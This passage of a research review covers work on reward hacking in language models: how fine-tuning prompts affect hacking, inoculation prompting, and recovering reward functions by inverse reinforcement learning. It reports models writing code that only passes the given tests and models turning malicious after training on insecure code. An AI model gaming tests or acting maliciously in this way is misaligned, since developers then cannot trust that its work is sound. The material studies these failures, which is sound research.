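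Leaving the instruction out of fine-tuning also made GPT-4o hack more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini hacked often before fine-tuning. They hacked less after fine-tuning without the instruction, but still more than after fine-tuning with it. Azarbal and colleagues tested the effect only on this kind of coding problem, and they don't think it explains why leading models hack today.

Turner, who suggested the idea behind the experiment, sees the result as a success for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. One commenter on the post points out that the fine-tuning data contained the suspicious reasoning as text, so we would expect the model to learn to write more of it. This makes the result weaker evidence for Turner's view than if the model had learned from hidden computations that never appeared in the data. Several commenters asked for a test that fine-tunes on the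 final answers alone, which would help to distinguish learning from the text from learning from hidden computations.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, use the same effect in the opposite direction. When some training responses contain an unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that only works on the given tests, they rewrite the prompts to ask for it. In four settings, this made the model less likely to learn the behaviour, without much loss of the skills it was supposed to learn. The requests that elicited the behaviour most strongly before training worked best.

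A toy model suggests why. Suppose a model hacks 5% of the time under an ordinary prompt, and that fine-tuning shifts the log odds of hacking by the same amount under every prompt. We train it on hacks until it hacks 95% of the time under the training prompt:

| Training prompt | Hacks under that prompt before training | Hacks under an ordinary prompt after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 95% |
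| Asks for hacks | 73% | 27% |
| Asks for hacks more forcefully | 95% | 5% |

The more the prompt already explains the hacks, the less the model has to change to reproduce them.

But the model may still have learned the behaviour under some prompts. A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, which can make a model behave maliciously in unrelated conversations too. Models trained with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" didn't become malicious under ordinary prompts, so tests using only those would have missed the behaviour that other prompts brought out. The models were malicious when a later prompt told them that they were evil, and to some degree when it said only that they wrote insecure code. Even a prompt saying that they wrote secure code brought back some of the malicious behaviour.

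### Reading a reward function off a language model

A developer can't assume that a model learned the intended goal, but inverse reinforcement learning might be able to recover the model's goal from its outputs. Researchers have tested this by training a language model on a known reward and then trying to reconstruct that reward from what the model writes.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They treated non-toxic outputs from the trained model as expert demonstrations and toxic outputs from the original model as inferior alternatives. Their reward function was a weighted sum of features from the original model's internal representation of the text. They fitted the weights to make the expert outputs score higher, penalising a pair in the wrong order twice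 as heavily.

The recovered rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one (the paper's abstract gives "up to 85%"). New models trained on these rewards did about as well as the originals, or better, on toxicity benchmarks.

These figures are weaker evidence about the trained model's goal than they seem. The researchers selected the pairs by toxicity, so a reward function could learn to recognise toxic text from the selection alone, even if training had barely changed the model. The recovered rewards also classified comments slightly more accurately than the reward function used in training, so the recovered and training rewards can't be the same, and accuracy on human labels doesn't measure how well the method recovered the training reward.

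Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, measured both. They collected 20,000 pairs, each with one response from the original model and one from the model trained against toxicity, and counted the second as preferred. Their method gives extra weight to "failures", pairs that the recovered reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. It finds them either from toxicity labels or from the scores alone, and demands a clearer preference on them. They compared the results with the training reward using a simple version of STARC, which removes differences in average and scale:

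| Maximum-entropy method | F1 score for predictions (higher is better) | Distance from training reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures found with labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures found from scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The F1 score combines the share of toxic or non-toxic texts that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label. On this version of the distance, two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would be about 1.4 apart. The method in the last row predicts best but is furthest from the reward that trained the model. Patel and colleagues write that this variant has the smallest distance, but their table shows that it has the largest.

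They also prove that the extra demands shrink the set of reward functions that fit the data. Any extra constraint does that, but it helps only if the set still contains the right reward function. When the training reward scores two responses equally, a method that requires a gap between them excludes that reward. This may have caused the problem in the last row, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake a real near-tie for an error. The recovered rewards were still useful for training. A new model trained on a failure-aware reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a standard recovered reward and 4% for the original reward.

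Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, report the closest match so far. For each prompt they mix one response from the trained model with several from the original, and train a reward network to pick out the trained model's response. The probability it assigns to response i is

exp(R(yᵢ)) / Σ exp(R(yⱼ)), the sum being over all the responses in the mix.

This works because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the original model's probabilities by exp(reward/β). For a given prompt, the responses whose probabilities grew by the largest factor therefore have the highest rewards. The recovered rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the training rewards in every set-up. New models trained on the recovered rewards won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the models they were meant to reproduce.

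Beigi and colleagues concede that several reward functions can lead to the same policy, and say they need only one that explains how training changed the model. But such an explanation exists for any pair of models, because direct preference optimisation derives a reward from the ratio of their probabilities, and the trained model is exactly optimal for that reward. This holds even if the model learned by copying examples, with no reward function involved. A successful reconstruction therefore shows that the reward summarises the change in behaviour on the sampled prompts, and a high correlation with the known reward shows that training on it had its intended effect there. Neither result shows that the model represents the reward or would pursue it elsewhere.

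On the CoinRun training levels, a reward for reaching the coin explains the agent's behaviour perfectly, and so does a reward for reaching the right-hand end. A researcher who inferred the coin reward from that behaviour would have matched the training reward exactly, but would still have predicted the wrong behaviour once the coin moved.

Recovered rewards can, however, suggest which behaviors to test. Beigi and colleagues break theirs down into features that add to or subtract from the score, and flag those that contribute unusually much to a small set of known hacks. They report that the flagged features identify hacked responses with over 90% precision, though the method requires examples of the kind of hack in question. If a flagged feature seems to reward length, a developer can write prompts for which the best answer is short and check whether the model still gives a long one.
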